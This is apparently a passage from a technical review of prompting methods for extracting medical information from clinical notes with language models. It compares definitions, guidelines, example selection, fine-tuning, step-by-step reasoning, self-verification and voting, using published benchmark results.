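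*ClinicalBench* (2026) provides the nearest measurement, though it tested question answering on hospital records, not extraction. A program with 122 trigger patterns, such as "family history of", labelled the status of each medical problem before the system answered. The labels improved results by an average of 16.1 percentage points on questions about negation, uncertainty, conditional statements and family history.

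Such labels can also lead to missed diagnoses. In a sample of 189 problems, the program made 20 errors, and in 11 of them it marked a problem "possible" when physicians considered it present. The cause was usually a nearby word such as "likely". A researcher who keeps only the problems marked "present" would miss these patients.

Using the prompt to describe the patterns a model misses seems to help less. Weng and colleagues added short explanations of the kinds of negation each model most often missed. On about 80 reports, without worked examples, F1 rose from 0.836 to 0.858 for Qwen3.6-Plus and fell from 0.878 to 0.858 for Gemma 4. They wrote the explanations using the same reports, so even the gain for Qwen3.6-Plus may be overestimated.

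### Rules in the prompt or in code

A prompt that names a staging manual without stating its rules relies on what the model learned about them in training. Huang and colleagues made the steps more explicit. Asking for the tumour size as a separate field raised accuracy on the development reports from 86.5% to 90%, and a worked example of how to combine the T and N categories raised it to 93.6%. Accuracy on the test reports was 89%.

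The example covered only T2a with no affected lymph nodes, which is stage IB. The model still assigned stage III to 26 test cases with a T3 tumour and no affected nodes, which are stage IIB according to the manual. The model evidently did not learn the rest of the table from one example, so the prompt should include every rule the task requires.

In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (2026), adding context to the prompt reduced the number of wrong and non-existent procedure codes. Here too, generally applicable rules seemed to have more effect than sample sentences.

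A fixed rule is usually better left to a program. The model extracts the size, and the program applies the thresholds. By size alone, the seventh edition's rule for lung tumours is:

```
up to 3 cm                     T1
more than 3 cm, up to 7 cm     T2
more than 7 cm                 T3
```

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested a system that recommends cancer treatment with and without the program that calculates the stage. Removing the program lowered the share of cases with exactly the right T, N and M categories by 18.8 percentage points. It lowered agreement with the reference treatment by only 1.3 points, probably because many staging errors did not change the recommended treatment. In a cancer registry, all of those errors would matter because the registry records the stage itself.

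The program can use only the information that the schema collects. One report in the study by Huang and colleagues described 2.1 cm and 6.6 cm tumours in different lobes of the same lung. The manual classifies this as T4, but GPT-3.5's answer was based on only the smaller tumour. If the schema had only one field for tumour size, the program would also get this wrong, so the schema needs a field for additional tumours.

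A program also cannot calculate a category when the size is missing, even if the pathologist has written "T2a". Extracting both the stated category and the measurements preserves the pathologist's category in such cases. If the stated and calculated categories differ, a person can check the report.

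## Definitions, guidelines and examples in the prompt

In an extraction prompt, a definition separates one label from another. For the invented note, defining a test as a procedure that measures or looks for a problem can help keep the model from labeling metformin as a test. A guideline states a convention that no definition of the label would settle, such as leaving "500 mg" out of the treatment. An example can show a convention that nobody wrote down. If annotators always marked "chest pain" but never the word "severe" in front of it, a few annotated sentences would show that pattern.

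The drawback of an example is that the model has to work out what it illustrates. If only "metformin" is marked in "Started metformin 500 mg", the reason may be that the annotators leave out all doses, or that they put doses under a label this prompt doesn't ask for. *GuideNER* goes further and argues that models do not learn from examples which text gets which label, so the prompt should describe what each label covers. Ye and Mitchell's experiment with mislabelled examples partly supports this. The wrong labels did little harm, but the models did learn from the examples how much text to mark.

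### Definitions that fit the labels, and one that did not

Xi and colleagues measured the effect of definitions separately for each label. They ran GPT-4o on articles about rare diseases, with one prompt per label and no examples. They began with the task and format, then added a definition, then rules for telling the label apart from similar ones. F1 was as follows:

| Label | Task and format | + definition | + rules | BioClinicalBERT (fine-tuned) |
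|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.614 | 0.587 | 0.702 | 0.704 |
| Disease | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.314 | 0.491 |
| Sign | 0.392 | 0.309 | 0.278 | 0.538 |
| Symptom | 0.090 | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.648 |

Defining a rare disease by prevalence limits, such as fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, lowered F1 slightly, possibly because articles often name a disease without giving its prevalence. Adding the rules then raised recall from 0.442 to 0.576. One rule was to treat abbreviations as separate disease names, which is a convention of the dataset and could account for much of the gain.

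For symptoms, adding a definition and rules to the prompt mainly reduced spurious extractions. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o returned about 635 spurious symptoms with the basic prompt, 270 with the definition added, and 182 with both the definition and the rules. It returned about 30 correct symptoms with each prompt.

For signs, the same kind of definition lowered recall from 0.362 to 0.221. The prompt defined a sign as objective evidence that somebody else can observe and a symptom as something only the patient feels, and told the model to return only signs. The annotators seem to have distinguished the two differently, since they marked 5,333 signs and only 396 symptoms. Of the 182 spurious symptoms, 101 exactly matched something the annotators had marked as a sign in the same article. A textbook definition can therefore lower the score when the annotators did not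 follow it.

Xi and colleagues also sorted the errors by type, but only for the best prompts with examples, so the analysis does not show which errors the definitions removed. The program matched answers to reference items by shared words. It recorded type errors and counted unmatched answers as spurious and unmatched reference items as missed. Missed items made up 29% of all outcomes for diseases, while spurious items made up 33% for signs and 46% for symptoms.

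The analysis found almost no type errors for rare diseases, but it could hardly have detected any, because the program compared each answer only with reference items of the same type. A sign that GPT-4o returned as a symptom therefore counted as spurious rather than as a type error. The 101 matches show that more than half of the apparently invented symptoms in the test without examples had been mislabeled.

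Medical facts helped less than definitions of the labels. To the prompts that had no examples, Xi and colleagues added short disease descriptions from Orphanet, a rare-disease database. Adding one description raised F1 for signs by 0.030, but adding two lowered F1 for rare diseases by 0.108. GPT-4o had probably already learned most of these facts, but not how the annotators had used the labels.

### Guidelines with and without examples

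*Efficient medical NER with limited data* (*International Journal of Medical Informatics*, 2025) is the most direct test of guidelines on clinical text. It compared eight prompt patterns that combined examples with guidelines of varying complexity. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the i2b2 2012 and 2014 datasets and on MedTxt-CR, a set of case reports. Adding detailed guidelines to prompts that already had examples improved recall and F1 in most cases.

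The study reports precision, recall and F1, but not error types. Higher recall may mean the models overlooked fewer items. Under exact matching, it may also mean they found the same items as before but corrected their boundaries or labels.

For prompts without separate examples, there is a test on GPT-5 and two other models, though it uses research abstracts and not patient notes. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, compared a minimal prompt with one that contained the full guidelines written for human annotators. These are the exact-match F1 scores without and with the guidelines:

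| Model | NCBI-Disease | BC5CDR | BioRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46, 0.73 | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.74, 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40, 0.63 | 0.68, 0.76 | 0.61, 0.67 |
| DeepSeek (reasoning version) | 0.31, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.64 | 0.45, 0.53 |

The gain was by far the largest on NCBI-Disease, whose annotators divided disease mentions into four types, including specific diseases, classes of disease and diseases used as modifiers. A model can hardly infer the distinctions between these types without definitions. BC5CDR has only two labels, which need much less explanation.

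On NCBI-Disease, the guidelines cut GPT-5's false positives from about 460 to 150 and its false negatives from about 410 to 250. A mention with the wrong label or boundaries counts as both a false positive and a false negative, so up to 160 of the corrected errors may have been in mentions that GPT-5 had already found. Kim and colleagues sorted errors by type only in the ten abstracts they used to revise the guidelines, so their results do not show how many were. None of the models named in these comparisons of definitions, guidelines and examples was released in 2026, and newer models may follow long guidelines better.

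In an earlier study, *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?*, Zhao and Goto (2025) put the same NCBI-Disease guidelines into a prompt in full and saw a negligible improvement. They suggest that the guidelines were too long for the model to find the relevant parts. Their task was also easier because it used a single disease label. GPT-4o already had an F1 of 0.676 on it without guidelines, so there was less for the guidelines to explain.

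### What frontier models got wrong as annotators

Zhao and Goto first examined how GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) failed on research abstracts and diagnosed three problems. The model did not pick up a dataset's unwritten conventions, and marked fewer words per disease than the annotators did, for example. Having to produce structured output left it no room to reason. The model also broke the annotation rules in medically sensible ways, such as marking "Parkinson's disease (PD)" as one item when the guidelines call for two, or marking "deficiency" alone as a disease.

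They illustrated these patterns with individual cases and did not count them, so the diagnosis doesn't show which problem was the most common. They then tested a remedy for each problem on GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), with these F1 scores:

| Prompt | BC5CDR chemicals | BC5CDR diseases | NCBI-Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions, three random examples | 0.775 | 0.519 | 0.676 |
| Three similar examples | 0.809 | 0.634 | 0.695 |
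| Similar examples, automatic prompt optimization | 0.825 | not tested | not tested |
| Similar examples, extracted guidelines | 0.845 | 0.659 | 0.767 |
| Reasoning first, no examples | 0.850 | 0.684 | 0.757 |
| Reasoning first, extracted guidelines | 0.902 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | 0.940 | 0.866 | 0.897 |

Zhao and Goto divided the guidelines by hand into short passages. They first gave the model the rules for finding and labelling items, then gave it the rules for special cases and told it to check its answers against them. This raised F1 by 0.025 to 0.072 when the prompt had similar examples, and by 0.052 to 0.076 when it had no examples and the model reasoned first. Part of the gain may come from the extra check rather than the guidelines.

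Similar gains in F1 could also come from reducing different kinds of error. On BC5CDR diseases, adding extracted guidelines to a prompt with examples reduced false positives, raising precision from 0.711 to 0.789 with almost no change in recall. When the model reasoned first, the same guidelines reduced false negatives, raising recall from 0.622 to 0.789 and lowering precision slightly.

In automatic prompt optimization, a language model compared the predicted labels with the correct ones in batches of 100 texts, criticized the prompt and revised it. A program kept the three best prompts in each of ten rounds. This raised F1 by 0.016 on chemicals and by 0.024 on sorting abstracts by topic, compared with using similar examples alone. Many of the new prompts contained useless material, such as a description of the label distribution in the last batch. Zhao and Goto do not recommend the method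 for routine use because the gains were small for the amount of computation required.

### A longer prompt that did worse

Baroian (2025) found in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* that a short prompt worked better than a long one. The short prompt had four rules and three one-line examples, while the long one had definitions, a list of common mistakes and five complete annotated posts. The texts came from CADEC, a collection of 1,250 forum posts in which patients describe the effects of their medicines, labelled for drugs, adverse drug reactions, diseases, symptoms and findings. Baroian also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 100 posts with the long prompt.

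| GPT-4o with | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.835 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| Long prompt | 0.729 | 0.854 | 0.787 |
| Long prompt, after fine-tuning | 0.853 | 0.889 | 0.871 |

The short prompt scored 4.4 points higher than the long one, and fine-tuning raised the long prompt's score by 8.5 points. (The paper's text gives these margins as 3% and 6%, which do not match its table.) Baroian did not classify the errors, but precision and recall partly show what changed. For every 100 reference answers, the long prompt produced about 32 false positives and the short one about 16. The long prompt missed slightly fewer answers, 15 compared with 17.

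The overall level of these scores is doubtful. GPT-4o with the short prompt beat three fine-tuned BERT models by 19 points or more, although trained classifiers usually win by a wide margin. Baroian notes that other researchers have reported quite different scores for some of the BERT models on this dataset and recommends repeating the experiments. The comparison between the two prompts is probably more reliable, because both were tested with the same model and texts.

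The long prompt may have failed because its instructions conflict. It requires exactly one tag per word, but its sample phrase "severe headache after taking aspirin" has five words and three tags. Some of its definitions also contradict the dataset. CADEC's annotators used "disease" and "symptom" only for the patient's reason for taking the medicine, whereas the prompt defines a disease as any diagnosed condition. One of the real posts could also mislead a model. In "stiffness, weakness & pain in both legs", the sample answer tags "stiffness" but not "weakness" or "pain", presumably because a single row of tags can't record overlapping items.

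The short prompt also contains faulty examples. One labels the headache in "mild headache from Lipitor" as a symptom, although it would be an adverse drug reaction in CADEC. Another labels joint pain caused by diabetes as a drug reaction. Faulty examples alone therefore cannot explain why the long prompt performed worse, though conflicting instructions may have contributed.

Prompt length is a weaker explanation for the drop in score, because the fine-tuned model received the same long prompt and scored highest. If the examples already conveyed the conventions, the rules would have been unnecessary. That would explain why adding the rules brought no improvement, but not why the score fell, since the lower-scoring prompt also contained the annotated posts.

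Only the short prompt tells the model to leave a word untagged when uncertain, and this rule may matter more than any of the above. It should reduce false positives and increase omissions, which is how the short prompt's results differ from the long prompt's. Baroian changed everything at once, so the experiment can't confirm that this rule caused the difference. A better test would add only this rule to the long prompt.

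### How to choose the examples

The simplest way to choose examples is at random from the annotated texts. The alternative is to find the annotated texts most similar to each new note. A program can do this by counting shared words and giving rare words more weight, a method called TF-IDF. It can also convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

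```
sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)
```

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For "Denies chest pain", a search using this score might find "No shortness of breath", which shares no words with it but shows how the annotators treat denied symptoms.

Token similarity uses an embedding for every token instead of one for the whole sentence. Win, Basilakis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Basics*, averaged the cosine similarities of tokens in the same position in the two sentences. Taken literally, the formula is sensitive to word order. If the annotated sentence is "Patient denies chest pain" and the other begins "Denies chest", the extra word at the start pairs "chest" with "denies".

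Choosing similar texts usually works better than choosing at random. Ge, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models*, tested four methods with GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and gpt-oss-120b. One of their five datasets came from the notes of intensive care patients. These are the average gains in F1 over random examples, in percentage points:

| Method | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
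|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 8.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 8.4 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Token embeddings (ColBERT) | 7.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Passage embeddings (DPR) | 6.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Simple word matching worked as well as more elaborate methods for choosing which examples to put in the prompt. Choosing them from only 100 annotated texts worked about as well as choosing from the full training set, so a hospital may not need a large annotated collection.

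Xi and colleagues found a similar advantage with GPT-4o. For diseases, random examples raised F1 only marginally from 0.314, while the most similar texts raised it to 0.518. For symptoms, no selection method beat the prompt without examples.

Win and colleagues favour token similarity, but the evidence for it is weak. All their prompts with examples scored between about 42% and 46%, and token embeddings did worse than sentence embeddings in Ge and colleagues' tests.

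None of these studies shows which errors the similar examples removed. Xi and colleagues classified errors only for their best prompts, and Ge and colleagues report only precision, recall and F1. A similar example may help by showing the convention that applies to the new text, or just by containing the same disease name with its label, which the model can copy. If the model is copying labels, the method would be less useful for diagnoses that nobody has annotated yet.

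The best number of examples also varies. With Llama 3 8B, Win and colleagues gained two to three points by going from three examples to six, but nothing more by going to ten. Ge and colleagues found that going from 10 to 20 examples raised GPT-4's score by 1.6 points and lowered Llama 3 70B's by 1.5. But *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* reports that, on non-clinical text, GPT-4o's F1 rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points on all four datasets between 100 and 500 examples. Gains therefore don't always stop at six or ten examples, although smaller models may produce more unreadable output as examples are added.

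### Fine-tuning as the comparison

Fine-tuning lets a model learn from far more examples than most prompts contain. Win and colleagues compared it with prompting on Llama 3 8B. They annotated 310 i2b2 discharge summaries with 18 detailed labels, such as brand name, generic name and tobacco use. The training set had 7,446 sentences. F1 was 18.13% with no examples, 45.61% with the best six examples and 81.24% after fine-tuning.

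In the paper, fine-tuning surpassed prompting with no examples and with six examples "by 63.11% and 35.63%". These figures are percentage-point differences in F1. In relative terms, the fine-tuned model's F1 was about 348% higher than the score with no examples and 78% higher than the score with six.

The table sets this result beside the two other studies that fine-tuned a GPT model:

| Study and label | Best F1, no examples | Best F1, with examples | F1 after fine-tuning | Training texts |
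|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win and colleagues, 18 labels | 0.181 | 0.456 | 0.812 | 7,446 sentences |
| Xi and colleagues, rare disease | 0.702 | 0.776 | 0.837 | 729 articles |
| Xi and colleagues, disease | 0.314 | 0.518 | 0.702 | 729 articles |
| Xi and colleagues, sign | 0.392 | 0.478 | 0.541 | 729 articles |
| Xi and colleagues, symptom | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.614 | 729 articles |
| Baroian, 5 labels | not tested | 0.831 | 0.871 | 100 posts |

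Fine-tuning outperformed prompting in every comparison, even though Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o mini and prompted GPT-4o. The margin was widest where there were many labels or where it was hard to describe how the annotators used them.

Win and colleagues directly measured one type of error, labels outside the permitted list. With no examples in the prompt, 7.75% of items had such a label. The best six examples removed most of these errors, reducing the share to 1.67%, although F1 was still below 50%. After fine-tuning, the share was at most 0.09%. They did not separate boundary errors from missed or mislabelled items, but precision and recall are a partial guide to the types of error. Without fine-tuning, the model had higher recall than precision and marked too much. After fine-tuning, precision was slightly higher than recall, at 82.0% against 80.5%.

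The symptom scores from Xi and colleagues show the same change more clearly. With the best examples in the prompt, GPT-4o returned about 210 spurious symptoms. The fine-tuned model returned about 20 and found nearly as many of the real ones.

A fine-tuned model may learn patterns specific to the labels it was trained on. Win and colleagues labeled the summaries with Comprehend Medical, Amazon's commercial extraction tool, and medical professionals then corrected the labels. If the professionals left some of the tool's labeling patterns in place, the fine-tuned model could learn them from thousands of sentences, while the prompted model was given at most ten. Part of the 36-point margin may therefore reflect agreement with the tool, and that part would disappear on notes that people had annotated from scratch.

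## Step-by-step reasoning, self-checking and voting

Definitions, guidelines and examples give the model more information. It's also possible to leave the information as it is and have the model do more work on each note. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), check its first answer in a second pass, or answer several times so that a program can take a vote. Each method could remove some errors from the invented note and add others:

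| Method | Error it could remove | Error it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | The mother's breast cancer recorded as the patient's | Diabetes, because the model argues its way there from metformin |
| Second pass | An overlooked drug, or a diagnosis without support | A correct item deleted, or an unsupported one added |
| Vote | A slip that occurs in one answer out of three | The loss of an item that only one answer found |

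### Reasoning before the answer

Step-by-step prompts became popular because they helped with mathematics and programming. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 95 models on 87 clinical tasks in nine languages. The tasks came from *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark that includes entity recognition in discharge summaries. The study compared prompting for the final answer only with prompting the model to solve the task step by step first.

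With the step-by-step prompt, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) scored lower. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. The largest gain among the other 13 models was 2.2 points. The weakest fifth of the models lost 9.9% of their score on average, compared with 5.8% for the strongest fifth. Four other pairs of prompts, tried on four models, also produced a drop.

These scores are averages over eight types of task, including question answering and summarization, so they don't show how much performance on extraction alone fell. Unreadable answers may account for part of the drop. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid step-by-step responses more than 90% of the time, which implies that some models did not.

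They attribute the loss to long reasoning and weak grounding in the note. The loss was greatest where the model wrote the most, and smallest where its reasoning stayed close to the medical concepts in the input. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. These are correlations, and a confusing note could cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer.

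The study also used another model, OpenAI's o3, to look for errors in the reasoning of four models on three tasks. It found unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and in 23% to 28% of the others'. The paper names omission as the other main failure, but that rests almost entirely on one medical model, Me-LLaMA-70B, which left out important facts in 87.8% of responses, compared with 3% or less for the other three. A clinician who reviewed a sample found that the models sometimes treated past conditions as current, which would be a status error in extraction.

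This audit is weak evidence about extraction, because its three tasks involved predicting death and diagnosing disease, which require far more inference than extraction does. It also covered only the step-by-step responses, so it can't show that the same errors were rarer without step-by-step reasoning.

### Models trained to reason

The results look different for models that learned to reason in training. The study's supplement has scores for Qwen3, an open-weight family in which the user can switch built-in reasoning on or off:

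| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off, plain prompt | Reasoning off, step-by-step prompt | Reasoning on, plain prompt | Reasoning on, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235B-A22B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the plain prompt, built-in reasoning raised every score by 1.7 to 6.1 points. When the same models were also asked to explain their steps, every score fell. The main result is therefore evidence against adding "step by step" to the prompt, but not against reasoning in general. Built-in reasoning may do better partly because the model finishes it before writing the answer, so the answer can stay short and easy to parse.

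Reasoning uses more tokens. *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* (2025) trained a model to reason about entities in general text and reports that the reasoning contributed to accuracy but used too many tokens to suit long documents.

Very small models seem to be the worst candidates for step-by-step prompting. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* found that it lowered scores on medical questions by 6.9 percentage points for Gemma-3 1B and 3.9 points for Gemma-3 4B. The paper suggests that such models "talk themselves out of" correct answers.

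Prompting a model to reason does help in some cases. In Zhao and Goto's tests on research abstracts, GPT-4o did better when it reasoned before answering. Jain and colleagues got a large gain for GPT-5 nano on pathology reports with a prompt that asked for the evidence step by step. Asking for evidence constrains the model's reasoning more than "think step by step" does, though nobody has compared the two directly on these reports.

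### Self-verification

A second pass relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, introduced the method to clinical extraction. After the first extraction, the same model receives three more kinds of request:

1. The omission step asks for items missing from the list.
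2. The evidence step asks for a quotation from the note to support each item.
3. The pruning step removes items that the quotation does not support.

In their example, the first extraction finds only hypertension. The omission step adds a right adrenal mass and liver fibrosis. The quotation for liver fibrosis shows that the doctors had ruled it out, so the pruning step deletes it.

The paper tests three OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier on finding billing codes for hospital notes, drug names in short clinical passages, and treatment groups in published trial abstracts. F1 rose in all 15 comparisons in the main table, by between 0.004 and 0.114. The paper gives an average gain of 0.056, but these 15 gains average 0.035. The 0.056 average probably also includes results for medication status (active, discontinued or neither), where GPT-4 reportedly gained more than 0.3.

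The separate steps did what one would expect on drug names:

| Steps used | Drug names: precision, recall, F1 | Billing codes (ICD-10): precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First extraction only | 0.929, 0.928, 0.929 | 0.544, 0.448, 0.487 |
| With omission step | 0.881, 0.946, 0.913 | 0.553, 0.501, 0.517 |
| With pruning step | 0.949, 0.916, 0.932 | 0.557, 0.451, 0.504 |
| All steps | 0.942, 0.928, 0.935 | 0.558, 0.498, 0.533 |

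For every 1,000 drug names in the reference, the omission step added roughly 18 correct names and nearly 60 wrong ones. Pruning removed most of the wrong names but also some correct ones, and recall returned to its original level. The omission step was more useful than pruning on billing codes, where the first extraction had missed more than half. The table has no separate result for the evidence step because pruning depends on the quotations from that step.

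A single long prompt containing all the requests did slightly worse than the plain extraction prompt, so the gain seems to come from the separate passes rather than the extra wording. For long notes, the omission step alone ran at least five times.

### When a second pass does harm

Suppose the first pass is wrong on a share e of the answers, and the second pass corrects a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share b of the right ones. It helps only if

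```
e × f  >  (1 − e) × b
```

If 5% of the answers are wrong and the second pass corrects half of them, it raises overall accuracy only if it spoils fewer than 2.6% of the right answers. If 30% are wrong and it again corrects half, it can spoil up to 21% of the right answers before overall accuracy falls.

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of checking and revision on real notes. Llama 3.1 8B looked for six symptoms and a family history of colorectal cancer in 578 notes from a Dallas health system. A checking step tested whether each quotation matched the note and supported the finding. When the model answered "no", the step searched the note for evidence it had missed. The model then revised the answers that failed, for up to five rounds. Precision rose from 0.764 to 0.849, while recall hardly changed (0.705 and 0.702).

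| Finding | Precision before checking | Labels corrected | Labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal pain | 0.47 | 43 | 8 |
| Abdominal pain | 0.79 | 21 | 9 |
| Rectal bleeding | 0.80 | 20 | 1 |
| Family history | 0.42 | 7 | 2 |
| Constipation | 0.91 | 4 | 5 |
| Diarrhoea | 0.94 | 2 | 7 |
| Weight loss | 0.89 | 1 | 3 |

Overall, checking corrected 98 labels and made 35 correct ones wrong. But for the three findings whose precision was already about 0.9 or higher, it corrected 7 labels and made 15 wrong. A hospital could measure this on its own notes and run the second pass only for fields where the model produces too many false positives.

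Some of the 133 changes also seem to depend on the limit of five rounds. In 59 cases the label switched between yes and no in every round until the limit. Five switches reverse the original label, whereas four or six would have restored it. The team flagged these cases for human review but included them in the scores.

Many of the checker's objections were to accurate quotations that the model had used to support the wrong finding. For example, the model cited bright red blood from the rectum as evidence of abdominal pain. Far fewer objections were to quotations that were not in the note.

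The second pass also found few missed items. In a further experiment, Hooman and colleagues re-examined 571 "no" answers that the model had been uncertain about. Of these, 53 were wrong. The review corrected 5 and created 35 new false positives. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls a similar weakness in checking AI-written clinical notes "omission blindness". A model can compare an extracted item with a passage, but to find an omission it has to reread the whole note, with the same chance of overlooking the same words.

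Checkers also raise many false alarms, but these do little damage if the correction step can reject them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used treatment guidelines rather than patient notes. About half of the checker's objections were unfounded, but the number of answers with real errors still fell from 284 at the first pass to 32 (1.7% of all answers).

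*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) included that kind of safeguard. Five small open-weight models answered 962 questions about discharge summaries, criticised their own answers, and rewrote the ones in which they found an error. Each model then kept the new answer only if it rated it no worse than the old one. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.9% for a DeepSeek model and by one to two points for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The changes for Qwen3 and BioMistral were not statistically significant. BioMistral often wrote unrelated medical text instead of a critique. The rewriting prompt also included a good answer to a question about a similar discharge summary, so the critique may not account for all of the improvement.

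### Self-reflection on published trials

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, compared step-by-step and self-reflection prompts with an ordinary prompt and sorted the errors by type. They tested models from early 2024 on 36 published sepsis trials rather than patient notes. The step-by-step prompt added "Let's think step by step", and the self-reflection prompt told the model to find problems in its previous answer and improve it.

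For background information, such as the study design and the patients' characteristics, the share of fields without an error was as follows, averaged over three sessions:

| Model | Original | Step by step | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 89.2% | 91.7% |

Self-reflection did best for all three, but the gains were no larger than the variation between sessions. In the first session, GPT-4o made more errors on background information with self-reflection (93) than with the original prompt (79).

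Clinical outcomes, such as the number of deaths in each group, were harder. Most errors there were omissions. These are the values that each model missed in the first session, out of 208:

| Model | Original | Step by step | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62 | 63 | 77 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 31 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 126 | 73 |

Gemini had left out most of the values. Self-reflection made it miss fewer, perhaps simply because it was asked again, but made the other two models miss more. Errors of other kinds were too rare to show a clear effect, with at most 11 incorrect and 5 fabricated values in any run. Self-reflection took 1.7 to 2.7 times as long.

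### What a vote can cancel

Answers that vary between sessions are an argument for voting. Suppose three answers to a yes-or-no question are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

```
3 × 0.1² × 0.9  +  0.1³  =  0.027 + 0.001  =  2.8%
```

If the three answers always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single answer. Real models fall between this case and fully independent errors. If 5% of the questions cause errors in all three answers and the remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time.

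Repeated answers from one model can share errors too. In the trial study, Gemini got 27.8% of the outcome values right, but its answers matched between sessions 56.9% of the time, so many of the wrong answers must have been the same each time. Rewording the question may not help much either. In the Finnish study of breast cancer records, most of the answers flagged as wrong under one wording were also flagged under the other.

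Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, distinguish two kinds of question that models get wrong. A question is bewildering if the model's guesses are scattered, and deceptive if the model tends towards one particular wrong answer. Voting cancels out scattered guesses, so with enough votes the majority is right if the model gives the correct answer more often than that particular wrong one, and wrong otherwise. If a model attributes the mother's cancer to the patient 60% of the time, taking the majority of three answers raises the error rate to 65%, and taking the majority of a very large number would make the error nearly certain.

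They tested repeated answers from Llama 3 8B on 500 heart ultrasound reports. The last column shows accuracy among the answers that remained when they required much stronger agreement:

| Field | Single answer | Vote | Strong agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction (pumping strength) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mitral valve narrowing | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Mitral valve leakage | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

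The vote itself gained at most four points. It was more useful for identifying doubtful answers, since a person can check the reports on which the votes disagree.

Using different models makes the votes more independent, but the models still often make the same errors. Outside medicine, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

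Different kinds of systems may complement one another better than similar ones. *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025) combined GPT models with BERT classifiers on radiology reports. In most of the cases that only the GPT models got right, the reporting software had inserted standard guideline text, which apparently caused the classifiers' errors.

### A prompt ensemble with an F1 of 0.95

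Voting on a list of extracted items is harder than voting on yes or no, because a program first has to decide which items are the same. In *LLM-based Prompt Ensemble for Reliable Medical Entity Recognition from EHRs*, Islam, Nipu and colleagues (2025) voted on items that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 extracted from the 2010 i2b2 notes. They ran three prompts, whose examples were one annotated document, 100 annotated sentences, or a list of 5,355 labelled terms. They embedded each extracted item with ClinicalBERT and grouped items with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. If at least two prompts agreed on a group's label, the item kept that label.

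At this threshold, "lower abd pain" matches "lower abdominal pain" (similarity 0.98), and "colitis" and "ulcer" narrowly miss being counted as a match (0.91).

The paper reports an F1 of 0.95 for GPT-4o with the ensemble and compares it favourably with the 0.924 of a system from the original competition, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.95 appears to cover only whether the model correctly labelled items it had already found. The paper scores finding the items separately, by similarity rather than by position in the note. For example, it counts "Urea n-25" as a match for "UREA N", which exact span matching would reject.

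The test set was a single document with 190 items. GPT-4o's results for finding them are less impressive, and the last column combines them into an F1 that ignores labels:

| Prompt | Items returned | Items matched | F1 for finding items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 76 | 71 | 0.53 |
| One document | 121 | 108 | 0.69 |
| 100 sentences | 117 | 112 | 0.73 |
| List of terms | 139 | 123 | 0.75 |
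| Ensemble of the last three | 75 | 70 | 0.53 |

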